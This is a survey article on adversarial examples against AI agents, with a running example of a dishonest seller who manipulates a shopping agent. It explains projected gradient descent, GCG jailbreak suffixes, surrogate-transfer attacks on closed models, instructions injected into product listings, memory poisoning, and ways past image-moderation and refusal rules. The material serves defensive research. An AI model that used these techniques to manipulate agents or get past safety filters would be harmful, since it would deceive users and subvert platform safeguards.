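# Adversarial examples against AI agents, and how they relate to indirect prompt injection and data poisoning

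## Agents, observations and what an attacker can control

An adversarial example is an input that someone has constructed, within stated limits, to make a trained machine-learning model give a wrong output or one of the attacker's choosing. In the standard example from image classification, someone makes small changes to the pixels of a photograph of a panda, and the model labels it a gibbon. That mistake does little harm, and Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) grant in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that critics could reasonably ask what consequences such attacks had.

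Adversarial examples can do more harm when they target an AI agent, because the agent's output is an action. Here, "agent" means a system that repeatedly observes, chooses an action with a learned model, acts, and observes the result. Such systems browse shops, answer email and write code, and in doing so they take in a lot of material that neither their user nor their developer wrote. Anyone who controls some of that material has some influence over what the agent does next.

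Adversarial examples are one way to use that influence. Another is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in third-party content so that an agent follows them instead of its user. In data poisoning, which usually starts earlier, the attacker corrupts the data that developers use to train or tune the model. All three can make an agent take the same wrong action, such as clicking the wrong button, and the boundaries between them are partly disputed. It therefore helps to first establish how an agent observes its environment and what an attacker can control.

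### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy the best kettle for no more than £40. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, describe what follows as a cycle around the agent's "context", the running record of everything relevant to the task:

1. The context starts out with the developer's system prompt, which holds guidelines and descriptions of the available tools. The agent's software appends the user's request.
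2. The software sends the context to a large language model.
3. The model returns a decision, either a tool call (open this page, click that button) or a final answer.
4. For a tool call, the software runs the tool, which acts on the outside environment. Here that is a shop's website.
5. The tool's response goes into the context, and the cycle returns to step 2.
6. Once the model returns a final answer, the agent passes it to the user.

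An observation is any input the agent receives from outside during a task, such as an image, a page, a document or a tool result. In the kettle task, the observations might be a page of search results on the first pass, a single listing on the next, and the checkout form on a later one.

The rule that maps task and observations to a choice of action is the policy. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Read More, Think More*, write it as a probability distribution, which in slightly simplified notation is

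π(aₜ | g, hₜ), with hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ)

Here g is the task, oₜ the observation at step t, aₜ the action at that step, and hₜ the history up to that point. After each action, the website moves to a new state and the agent receives a new observation. Enomoto and colleagues model this as a partially observable Markov decision process. Partial observability matters most for security, because the agent only ever sees a rendering of the world's state and has no direct way to check, for example, that the kettle in the photograph is the kettle in the warehouse.

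When the policy is a language model, an action is a short string of tokens (words or word fragments) that the model generates one after another. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026), a paper on planning for long web tasks, accordingly gives the probability of an action as a product. Adapted to the notation above:

π(aₜ | g, hₜ) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The y's are the tokens of the action, and x is the single sequence that encodes the task and the history. The user's price limit and the seller's sales talk are both in x. The formula does not mark which tokens carry authority, so the model has to infer this from the input.

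### How outside content gets in

A web agent can receive a page as HTML (the page's source code), as an accessibility tree (a compact outline that keeps mainly the interactive elements), as a screenshot, or as a mixture of these. Developers have tended to trim this input. Enomoto and colleagues tested whether trimming helps on 330 workplace tasks, such as ordering items and filling in forms. Full HTML took about 57,000 input tokens per step, compared with about 6,700 for the accessibility tree. With its reasoning effort set high, GPT-5.1 completed 73.3% of tasks from HTML and 55.8% from the tree. The much smaller open model gpt-oss-20b did better with the tree, completing 46.4% of tasks compared with 27.6% from HTML. Keeping earlier observations in the input also helped most models.

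The study is relevant to attacks, although it does not examine them. Developers of capable agents have a performance reason to pass more of each page to the model and to keep it for longer, and both give outsiders more opportunity to influence the agent. For example, a listing that the agent opened at step two may still be in its input when it pays at step nine.

*Mind the Web* (2025), a study of web-agent security, lists blog comments, product reviews, social media posts and advertisements as places where an attacker can write content that an agent reads. It also lists text inside images, for agents that work from screenshots. *ANGLER* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds pop-ups and sponsored slots. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a broader survey of agents, adds memory and the names and descriptions of third-party tools. Agent memory and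 retrieval stores hold records outside the model's weights. The software fetches these records into the model's input in later tasks, so a record saved on Monday can affect a purchase on Friday.

A single observation can also combine content from several sources. Choi and colleagues give the example of an email, where the mail service generates the sender field, a stranger writes the subject and body, and the model receives all of it as one block. Similarly, on a shop page, the platform supplies the price field and the seller's identity, while the seller supplies the title, description and photograph.

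### Four questions about the attacker

A threat model describes what the assumed attacker wants, what he can change, what he knows about the model, and at which stage he acts.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that classifies attacks on AI systems, gives the fullest list of attackers' goals. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it produce outputs that serve the attacker's ends (an integrity violation), extract private information, or get round the owner's restrictions on its use. A seller who wants an agent to put his kettle in the basket is attempting an integrity violation. He probably also wants to avoid getting caught. Zhang and colleagues therefore count an attack as successful only if the model behaves as the attacker wishes and the image looks like a routine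 submission to an auditor who inspects it afterwards.

What the attacker can change is a matter of capabilities. For generative AI, the kind of model behind most current agents, Vassilev and colleagues name four:

- Query access: he can submit inputs to the model and see what comes back, like any customer of a chatbot.
- Resource control: he can change content that the system will later read, such as a web page or a document, without access to the system itself.
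- Training data control: he can insert or modify some of the samples from which the model learns.
- Model control: he can alter the model's parameters, for instance through a public fine-tuning service or because anyone can download the weights.

The kettle seller has resource control over one listing. Studies differ on whether he also has query access. Zhang and colleagues expect a real attacker to test his images first, through the model's public interface or a private account. In *Standing, Not Truth* (2026), a paper on how agents select among catalogue entries, the attacker publishes his text and never contacts the agent.

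The third question is how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which show how each small change to an input would shift the output. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's outputs, and may not see even those. Grey-box attackers fall in between. The access an attack requires depends on its type. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting attacks on web agents, lists optimising pixel changes against the agent's own model as requiring white-box access, and posting a malicious message on Reddit as requiring only black-box access.

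An attacker can still try pixel attacks on commercial models with secret weights. They can optimise the image against a public model, called the surrogate, and hope that it also works on the hidden one, which is known as transfer. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker in this position, with black-box access to the target and white-box access to one or more public vision encoders (the components that turn an image into numbers a language model can use).

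The fourth question is when the attacker acts. An attacker who acts at the time of use leaves the policy π unchanged and alters what it is conditioned on, usually part of an observation, while one who acts during training changes π itself. Kim and colleagues classify attackers by their access at the moment of the attack, so they do not count preparation time. Under their scheme, a seller who spends a month working with a surrogate model and then uploads one picture is an external adversary, the most constrained kind and, in their view, a highly realistic one.

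### Attack success rates, and why they rarely compare

Most studies in this field report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker reaches a stated goal. This rate depends at least as much on what the researchers chose to count as on the model or the attack.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a comparison of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. The developers of Generation Exploitation reported that their method succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for an older one. They had scored one answer per request for the older method, but had drawn 392 answers per request for their own and scored the most promising. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues then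 sampled 50 answers to each harmful request with no jailbreak, at a setting that makes outputs highly random. This succeeded on 83% of requests with Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safer models in the evaluation they were re-examining.

The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded adds its own error. In another of their examples, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. But it overcounts successes on one system and undercounts them on the other, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

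Studies of attacks on agents also differ in what they count as success. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) explains that WASP, a benchmark of prompt injection against web agents, has two success rates. The intermediate rate counts attacks that divert the agent at any point, and the end-to-end rate counts those in which the agent completes the attacker's task. Huang and colleagues likewise record separately whether an agent clicks the bait and whether the unauthorised change is still in place on the website when the agent stops. On the second, stricter measure, their adaptive attacker succeeded in 20.36% of runs, averaged over eight agents. *MUZZLE* (2026), which also automates attacks on web agents, reports 86.7%. But it used only objectives for which a working attack had already been confirmed, and ran each one ten times, so the figure measures how reliably known attacks repeat. Comparing it with the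 20.36% would not show which method is more dangerous. *MUZZLE* also cautions that differences in environment and objectives hinder a direct comparison with WASP. Vassilev and colleagues complain more broadly that results across papers on defences are "routinely incomparable".

An attack's success rate also needs to be compared with how often the same outcome occurs without an attack. In the shopping tests in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (Qian and Kang, 2026), an attack succeeds if the agent picks a particular expensive item over a cheap one. Agents did so in 4% of scenarios with no attack.

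### The kettle and the dishonest seller

The kettle task is the running example from here on. The user wants the best kettle under the price limit, and one of the many sellers is dishonest and controls one listing. His position is close to that of the attacker in *Standing, Not Truth*, who has a genuine account and can read the whole public catalogue but can write only in his own entry. As in that paper, the attack can succeed only if the seller's material reaches the context in which the agent decides and bears on the criterion the agent uses to decide.

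*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports experiments in which a shopping agent chose among eight products in 200 trials, with their positions on the page shuffled each time. The researchers then had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing any features, and ran the trials again. Any resulting gain in sales is ordinary marketing rather than an attack, and it is the fair baseline for judging the dishonest seller's gains in the five variants below.

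- **Variant A.** The seller alters pixels of his product photo so that the agent prefers his kettle. To a human shopper the photo looks the same as before.
- **Variant B.** He writes an instruction to the agent in the product description, telling it to buy this kettle whatever the user asked for. The agent comes across the instruction when it opens the listing.
- **Variant C.** He plants false data in the description in a form that resembles the page's own metadata, such as a price or a rating from the platform. The text contains no instruction, and the agent goes on with the user's task using the wrong facts.
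- **Variant D.** He gets a false record into the agent's memory or retrieval store, for example that this user was happy with his brand last time. In a later task the software fetches the record, and the agent chooses his kettle on the strength of it.
- **Variant E.** He plants data in the material from which a developer will train the agent's model, so that the model learns to associate a certain logo with a purchase. Months later he puts the logo on his listing, and the agent buys.

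Published experiments resemble some of these variants but seldom match them exactly. Qian and Kang study a merchant who can change only his own product images, which is almost exactly variant A. However, their attacker also knows how the agent's screen will be laid out, which they acknowledge makes him stronger than a merchant who simply uploads a file. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) includes an attack similar to variant B, but with the seller as the victim. An instruction in a customer review is disguised as a safety alert and is meant to make the agent post a damaging review of the product.

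## What makes an observation an adversarial example

In variant A, the seller wants a photo that looks like his kettle to a shopper but makes the agent rate the kettle higher. A vast number of images look like his original photo, and he needs to find one that has this effect. Researchers usually state this search as an optimisation problem in which the attacker starts from a genuine input and picks the most harmful change he can make to it.

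### The definition

Call the original input x. For a photo, x is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each colour at each pixel, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. The change d is a list of the same length, so the agent receives x + d. The allowed set S contains every change the attacker may make. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer y. In an untargeted attack any mistake will do, and the attacker's problem is to

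maximise L(x + d, y) over all d in S

In a targeted attack he wants one particular output, y*, so he has to

maximise p(y* | x + d) over all d in S

where p is the probability that the model gives to that output. If the model is an agent's policy, x is an observation and y* can be an action such as "add to basket". The seller needs a targeted attack, since an agent that mistakes his kettle for a toaster will not buy it.

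The perturbation budget is part of S. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use S to formalise the attacker's power over the input, and in their experiments they cap the change to each pixel value:

−ε ≤ dᵢ ≤ ε for every i

Digital images usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers tend to write ε as a fraction of 255. An ε of 8/255 means that no value changes by more than 8.

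### Why tiny changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard explanation. Suppose a model scores a photo by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. A positive score means "premium kettle" and a negative one means "basic kettle". The seller's photo scores −1.

The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.02, or about five steps on the 0–255 scale. He brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 to the score, so 10,000 changes raise it by 2, from −1 to +1, and the model now classifies the kettle as premium.

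In general, the score moves by the budget times the average size of a weight times the number of pixels. With four times as many pixels and weights of the same size, it would move by 8, without any pixel changing more than before. Random noise moves the score much less because its contributions mostly cancel out. If the seller chose the direction of each change by coin toss, the score would typically move by 0.0002 × √10,000 = 0.02, a hundredth of what the attack achieves. A model can therefore handle random noise well, such as the grain in a camera image, and still be easy to attack.

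Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits readable to people. They argued that deep networks, though not linear overall, behave linearly enough over short distances for the same thing to happen.

Researchers have disputed this explanation. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes two alternatives. An older view holds that adversarial examples lie in small pockets of the input space that natural data almost never reaches. A later one attributes them to predictive but non-robust features, which are patterns that help the model guess the right label but that a small change can reverse. The arithmetic above still holds for linear models, and the dispute is over how much of the behaviour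 of deep networks it explains.

### Projected gradient descent

For a linear model, one step finds the best attack. In a deep network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others, so the attacker takes many small steps and recalculates after each one. The usual method is projected gradient descent. Against a model whose weights he knows, it works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
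2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For each pixel value, it shows whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss. For a targeted attack, move in the direction that makes y* more probable.
4. Bring back any value that has left the budget. If a pixel started at 0.50 with a budget of 0.02 and now stands at 0.525, it goes back to 0.52. This is the "projection".
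5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising, and perhaps start again from another random point.

In symbols, step by step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. The method uses only the sign of the gradient because each pixel has its own limit, so changing one pixel less would not allow a larger change to another. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a single step of this kind, called the fast gradient sign method.

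The method could in principle get stuck at a poor solution. Mądry and colleagues checked this on two sets of small images by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of five examples. The runs ended at many different images but at very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated worse cases could exist. A successful attack therefore proves that a harmful change exists within the budget, but a failed attack does not rule one out.

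### When the input is text

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but can only change a token by replacing it with another from the vocabulary, and there are far too many possible combinations to try them all. For this reason, several research groups had failed to build reliable automatic attacks on chatbots before *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an attack called greedy coordinate gradient.

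Their attack appends a string of tokens to a user's request without changing the request. The gradient still helps, because the model converts each token into numbers internally. For each position in the string, the gradient roughly estimates how much each possible replacement would lower the loss, which here measures how improbable the attacker's chosen output is. The estimate is unreliable because it holds only for small changes to those numbers, and replacing a token changes them a lot. So the method uses it only to shortlist replacements. It then runs the model on a random sample of single replacements from the shortlist, keeps the one that lowers the loss most, and repeats the process.

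Zou and colleagues used the method to jailbreak chatbots. On the open model Vicuna, it produced the exact target text for 88 of 100 test strings, compared with 25 for AutoPrompt, a similar method that chooses one position before testing replacements. Strings optimised on open models also worked on commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but 2.1% on Claude. Those models are now outdated, but the search principle is still used, including to optimise the wording of injected instructions.

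The text attack also fits the definition above, but its allowed set is quite different. S now contains every string of a given length in a given place, however odd, and a person reading the input would see the string at once.

### Attacking a model with hidden weights

If a commercial agent's weights are secret, the kettle seller has to craft the adversarial example on a public surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the agent. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) explains why this often fails. Each gradient step exploits both weaknesses that many models share and quirks of the surrogate, and the attacker cannot easily separate the two.

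One remedy is to use several surrogates at once, because a change that fools all of them probably relies less on the quirks of any one. When Qian and Kang attacked GPT-4o through a single surrogate, they succeeded in 13% or 16% of cases, depending on the surrogate. Using both together raised this to 41%, and adding two more raised it only to 45%. They describe these figures as rounded and only descriptive. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) found no such benefit from attacking more models at once, but its ten image classifiers had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting point. Extra surrogates may help mainly when they differ from one another.

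Another remedy is to filter the gradient. Yuan, Mao and colleagues argue in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) that the surrogate's quirks appear mostly as fine-grained patterns in the gradient, so they weaken those patterns before each step. They tested the method on 15 models from seven vendors, using 1,000 pairs of images and a perturbation budget of 16/255. An attack counted as successful if the model's caption for the altered image resembled its caption for the target image. On Claude Opus 4.6, the filtered attack succeeded 12.3 percentage points more often than the best earlier method.

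Some attacks hardly transfer between models. In 2024, two groups found that images optimised to jailbreak one vision-language model did not work on others, even though text jailbreaks did. Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation. Two networks can compute the same function but encode their input differently inside, as if one had rotated the other's coordinates. An altered input works equally well on both, because they give the same output for every input. But a change designed for one network's internal encoding pushes the other in an unrelated direction when applied there. If the rotation is random and the encoding has H dimensions, the average size of the effect on the second network is about √(2/(πH)) of the effect on the first. For H = 4,096 that is 1.2%, and half the time the effect is in the opposite direction.

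On their account, text is a vision-language model's natural input, while an image acts more like a change to the model's internal encoding, because an adapter feeds the encoded picture into the language model. Image attacks should then transfer only between models with similar encodings. This would also explain why attacks that make a model misrecognise a picture do much better than image jailbreaks. The misrecognition attacks target the vision encoder, and many encoders resemble CLIP, a family of public models trained to place images and matching captions close together in one numerical space. Qian and Kang's results are consistent with this. Their attack succeeded in 82% of trials with a CLIP encoder, but in only 45% and 39% with two encoders outside that family. Text attacks also transfer unevenly. Gupta and colleagues optimised text strings on two vision-language models at a time and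 tested them on 14 others, where a single string's success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

### Do production models still misread perturbed images?

The most extensive evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who deliberately used old techniques. They ran projected gradient descent against several public CLIP models and submitted the resulting images to six commercial or openly released models: OpenAI's GPT 5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok 4.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus. Some experiments used image generators from the same vendors.

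Each attack has a source image, which people see, and a target, which the model is supposed to see in its place. The target can be another image or a short text. The attacker searches for

maximise the sum of sim( f(x′), f(target) ) over all surrogates f, with every value of x′ within ε of the source

where f turns an image or text into its position in the surrogate's numerical space and sim measures how closely two positions align. The budget was 8/255 unless stated otherwise. Nothing in the formula mentions the question that a user will ask. The attacker changes what the picture appears to show and leaves the model to answer honestly about it.

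In one experiment, eight photographs of well-known historical events were shifted towards the text "fake news", and each model was asked five times whether the event was real. In another, photos of ten public figures were each shifted towards each of the other nine, making 90 images. GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were not tested in this second experiment because they refuse to identify people.

| Model | Real event called fake | Person taken for the chosen target | True person not recognised |
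|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | – | – |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | 22.2% | 84.4% |

The two right-hand columns show how much harder a targeted attack is than an untargeted one. Almost all of these images kept the model from recognizing the person, but even on the most vulnerable model, only about half produced the identity the attacker wanted.

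Perturbed images also got past content rules. Three image generators had refused to redraw a set of explicit pictures as cartoons. After Zhang and colleagues perturbed the pictures so that the models would read them as dolls or teddy bears, the generators accepted between 70% and 100% of the requests, depending on the model and the target. A rule against generating pictures of public figures failed for 86% of perturbed photos, and in a sample checked by hand, most of the results still showed the real person. The part of the system that decides whether to act seems to have relied on the false content, while the part that drew the picture used the visible content.

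The shopping tests are the closest to the kettle example. When shown a $50 watch and a $440 watch, all six models recommended the more expensive one. After Zhang and colleagues shifted the cheap watch's photo towards a Rolex, all six recommended the cheap watch instead. They also shifted a photo of a candy watch towards an Apple Watch and put it in a screenshot of Amazon search results. The browser agent ChatGPT Atlas recommended the candy watch as "more premium" than the alternatives. In a sabotage test, they shifted an Apple Watch towards a toy with a perturbation budget of only 4/255. They report in one place that "most" models changed their recommendation and in another that "all" did. These demonstrations used single pairs of products, so they do not give a success rate for shopping agents in general.

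The attacks also failed in informative ways:

- **Text in the picture.** When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model they tested, probably because the models could read the text. Altering the whole screenshot worked on some models, but not if the user asked what the article said. Medicine boxes required a budget of 32/255. Five models then called a drug that causes birth defects safe in pregnancy, in all five attempts each, while Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning.
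- **Talkative models.** Asked to compare two pairs of shoes, Grok recommended a worn-out, brandless pair and praised its Air Jordan styling, which might make a buyer suspicious.
- **Small budgets.** At 4/255, almost no image in the identity test produced the chosen target. At 16/255, far more did, but the changes were also easier to see.
- **Visible traces.** Even small perturbations can leave visible patterns in high-resolution images. When asked which of two images someone had manipulated, the models picked the right one, although they had just failed to see that both showed the same person.

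Attacks of this kind cannot produce some outcomes. Zhang and colleagues point out that even an attacker who could make a model see any picture he liked could not get a model with access to current news to name a living person when asked who died today. Similarly, the kettle seller can make his kettle look luxurious, but his photo will not hide its £60 price if the agent takes the price from the page's text.

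Zhang and colleagues call their success rates lower bounds, because a real attacker could try several images in private and publish only the best. This is plausible, but they also chose suitable source and target images by hand, and attacks on arbitrary pairs might succeed less often. Their results cover models released up to April 2026, and newer models need their own tests. The study does establish that the tested models misread perturbed images even though the attacker had no access to their weights. Yuan and colleagues' results on a larger set of images support this for models from several of the same vendors.

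### Does the change have to be invisible?

Much of the literature assumes that an adversarial example must look unchanged to people. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reject this. For them, an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, and how far it lies from some original matters only if the attacker has a reason to stay close. They distinguish five limits that an attacker might face, to which the kettle seller adds a case each:

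| Limit on the attacker | Example from Gilmer and colleagues | The kettle seller |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell the input from the original | None found | The new photo matches the old one even side by side |
| The content of a given original must survive | A pirated boxing match, edited to get past a copyright filter | Any edit that still shows this kettle |
| The input must not look suspicious | An advert that secretly commands a voice assistant | Any believable product photo |
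| The input must carry some content | Spam that delivers its advertisement | Any image that offers a kettle |
| No limit | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | Any image at all |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" found no convincing case of a real product or service where an attacker would need to make changes that a person couldn't distinguish from the original. In its best-known example, researchers had proposed subtle changes to a stop sign that would make a self-driving car misread it, but an attacker could simply knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The paper also objects to using the mathematical distance between images to measure how visible a change is. Moving a whole image by one pixel is barely noticeable but changes many pixel values by a lot, while two images at the same distance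 from an original can look very different to a person.

An adversarial change to an image can be visible to people. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial image-moderation services with edits that anyone can make in a photo editor. Inverting the colours of pornographic images that each service had flagged got 43.97% of them past Amazon's service, 8.11% past OpenAI's and 6.29% past Google's. This required no optimisation, and people could still recognise what the images showed.

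Zhang and colleagues reply that AI assistants have created the missing case. They argue that the attack is harmful because a user who sees an ordinary photo has no warning that the model is responding to something else. This argument holds against the stop sign comparison. The seller could upload a picture of a luxury kettle, the equivalent of knocking over the sign, but a buyer or an auditor would soon notice that it showed a different product. The argument gives weaker support for requiring strict invisibility. A shopper never sees the seller's original photo, so a perturbed one only has to look like a normal picture of that kettle, which falls under the second or third limit in the table above. A famous news photograph is a harder case, since viewers may remember the original.

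A numerical budget is still worth keeping because it makes attacks and defences measurable. If a change is small enough, researchers can assume that the correct answer has not changed, without having a person check every image. Once they have fixed S, they can also guarantee that if the loss stays low for every change in S, no allowed attack succeeds. Alecci and colleagues also needed a limit, even though they were not interested in invisible changes. Enough blur or noise destroys an image, and getting a destroyed image past a filter means nothing. They therefore required a minimum similarity to the original for edits of adjustable strength.

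Gilmer and colleagues accept that clear rules helped the field grow, but they object to treating a good score under those rules as security. Mądry and colleagues had trained a digit classifier that kept more than 89% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried within its budget. Gilmer and colleagues left the digits alone and changed the background pixels as much as they liked. Anyone could still read the digits, but the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. A budget is therefore useful as a unit of measurement but a poor description of what an attacker will do. An adversarial example still needs a stated limit of some kind, because otherwise nobody can say what an attack achieved.

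### Patches, inputs made from scratch and natural errors

An adversarial patch meets this definition, using the same formula with a different S. The attacker may change one region by any amount but nothing outside it, so a patch can be as conspicuous as a sticker. Physical attacks on robots often use patches because a printed patch can survive changes in distance and lighting that would wipe out a faint pattern.

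Inputs made from scratch fit this definition less well, since there is no original x to change. Spammers, for example, compose images whose text a person can read but a filter misses. One can restate the problem so that the attacker chooses a whole input from a set of acceptable ones, such as all images that deliver the advertisement, but it is then hard to decide what belongs to the set. A computer can quickly check whether a change stays within a limit of 8/255, but only people can judge whether a photo is a believable picture of a kettle, and they may disagree.

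Errors that nobody designed are the hardest to classify. Every model makes some mistakes on ordinary inputs, and Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which an attacker submits such inputs unchanged until the model gets one wrong. The attack works against any model with a non-zero error rate, and it works better against models whose defences have raised that rate, as many published defences did. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees in a section of his own. He argues that security depends on whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models, and that the error rate on ordinary inputs is a poor measure of this. For example, the fast gradient sign method reaches only a tiny fraction of all possible images, but it almost always finds an error there.

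Suppose an honest seller's photo happens to have a reflection that makes the agent overrate his kettle. This is an ordinary error, because nobody searched for the reflection. If the dishonest seller takes ten normal photos, tries each on the agent and uploads the one it rates highest, he has solved the same optimisation problem as before, with an allowed set of ten. The two sellers' photos might be identical, so whether a photo is an adversarial example depends on how the seller arrived at it and can't be settled by inspecting the image.

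## How a changed observation becomes a changed action

An agent's mistakes carry over because each action changes what the agent observes next, whereas a classifier's mistake on one photo has no effect on the next photo it receives. Suppose the altered photo in variant A gets the shopping agent to open the dishonest seller's listing. The seller controlled only one of many tiles on the search page, but he wrote the title and description and chose every picture on the listing page, so one wrong click gives him control over much more of the agent's input.

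The photo can influence the agent only through its policy. The altered pixels change part of the history hₜ, which shifts the probabilities in π(aₜ | g, hₜ). How much a shift matters depends on how the agent turns probabilities into actions. If the agent assigns a 70% probability to choosing an honest listing and 30% to a dishonest one, and always takes the most probable action, a shift to 55% and 45% has no effect, but a shift to 49% and 51% makes it choose the dishonest listing. If it instead draws its action at random according to the probabilities, even a small shift changes the odds. For a robot arm that outputs continuous movements, almost any shift moves the gripper slightly off course, and whether this does any harm depends on the later steps.

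Attackers also differ in how many of the agent's actions they need to influence. The kettle seller needs only one purchase. A saboteur who wants a robot to fail can cause the failure at any point in the task, but one who wants the robot to end up in a particular place has to steer it through a series of steps.

### Sensor, environment or opponent

An attacker can mislead an agent by falsifying its sensor readings. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that plans its route by GPS. If the coordinates are wrong, the car can hit a wall even though the road is unchanged, because it follows a route that would have been safe from its reported position.

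An attacker can also change the environment instead of the sensors, so that the agent's observations are accurate but acting on them leads to harm. Researchers model this by letting the agent see the real state while an adversary chooses how the environment responds to the agent's actions, for instance by altering the friction of a surface. The kettle seller could list his kettle at £39 and add a £15 handling fee at the last stage of checkout. Every page the agent reads is accurate, but putting this kettle in the basket leads to a higher price than the search page suggested.

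In the remaining case, the attacker is another agent whose behaviour is the input. If the shop allowed haggling, the seller could run a bot that negotiates with the shopping agent. Game theorists call this a Markov game, in which both sides see the true state and change it through their moves.

Physical attacks on robots are hard to place in this division. A camera that films a printed patch on a table records it correctly, because the patch is really there. Researchers still tend to treat the image as a false reading, because the patch does not change the objects that the robot has to move. This is literally true in the simulator used in *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), where nothing can collide with the patch. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a textured ball, which might also physically get in the robot's way. The altered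 kettle photo is ambiguous too. The agent sees the exact file that the seller uploaded, but the file misrepresents the kettle. It is a false reading if the state of the world means the kettle, but not if it means the page.

### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues analyse the falsified reading mathematically. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. It has states s, actions a, probabilities p(s′ | s, a) of moving to a new state s′, and a reward R for each move. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. To this they add an adversary ν, who changes what the agent sees. Each step then works as follows:

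1. The environment is in its true state s.
2. The adversary shows the agent a state ν(s), which he has to pick from an allowed set B(s).
3. The agent chooses an action from π(a | ν(s)).
4. The environment responds to this action from the true state s, and the agent receives the reward for what really happened.

B(s) plays the same role as the allowed set S in the definition of an adversarial example. It usually contains states close to s, such as positions within a sensor's margin of error. The model differs from the partially observable process that Enomoto and colleagues use for web agents. In that process, the agent's view is also imperfect, but the errors follow fixed probabilities, while ν picks the most damaging error in every state.

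The value of a policy in a state is the total discounted reward that it can expect from there. Against the strongest adversary, this value, written Ṽ, satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′) ]

The false state ŝ appears only inside the policy, and the true state s determines everything else. The last term, γṼ(s′), counts future reward, so the attack targets the whole task. The strongest adversary may let the agent collect a small reward now if that leads it towards a mistake that loses more reward later.

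If the attacker always alters a given state in the same way, the attacked agent behaves like an agent that sees the true state but follows a different policy, as *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes. The attacker has in effect replaced the policy without changing the model's weights. In each state, though, he can only choose among the behaviours that the original policy already shows for some observation in B(s). If no allowed photo would make the shopping agent skip the price check, the attacker cannot make it skip the check by altering the photo.

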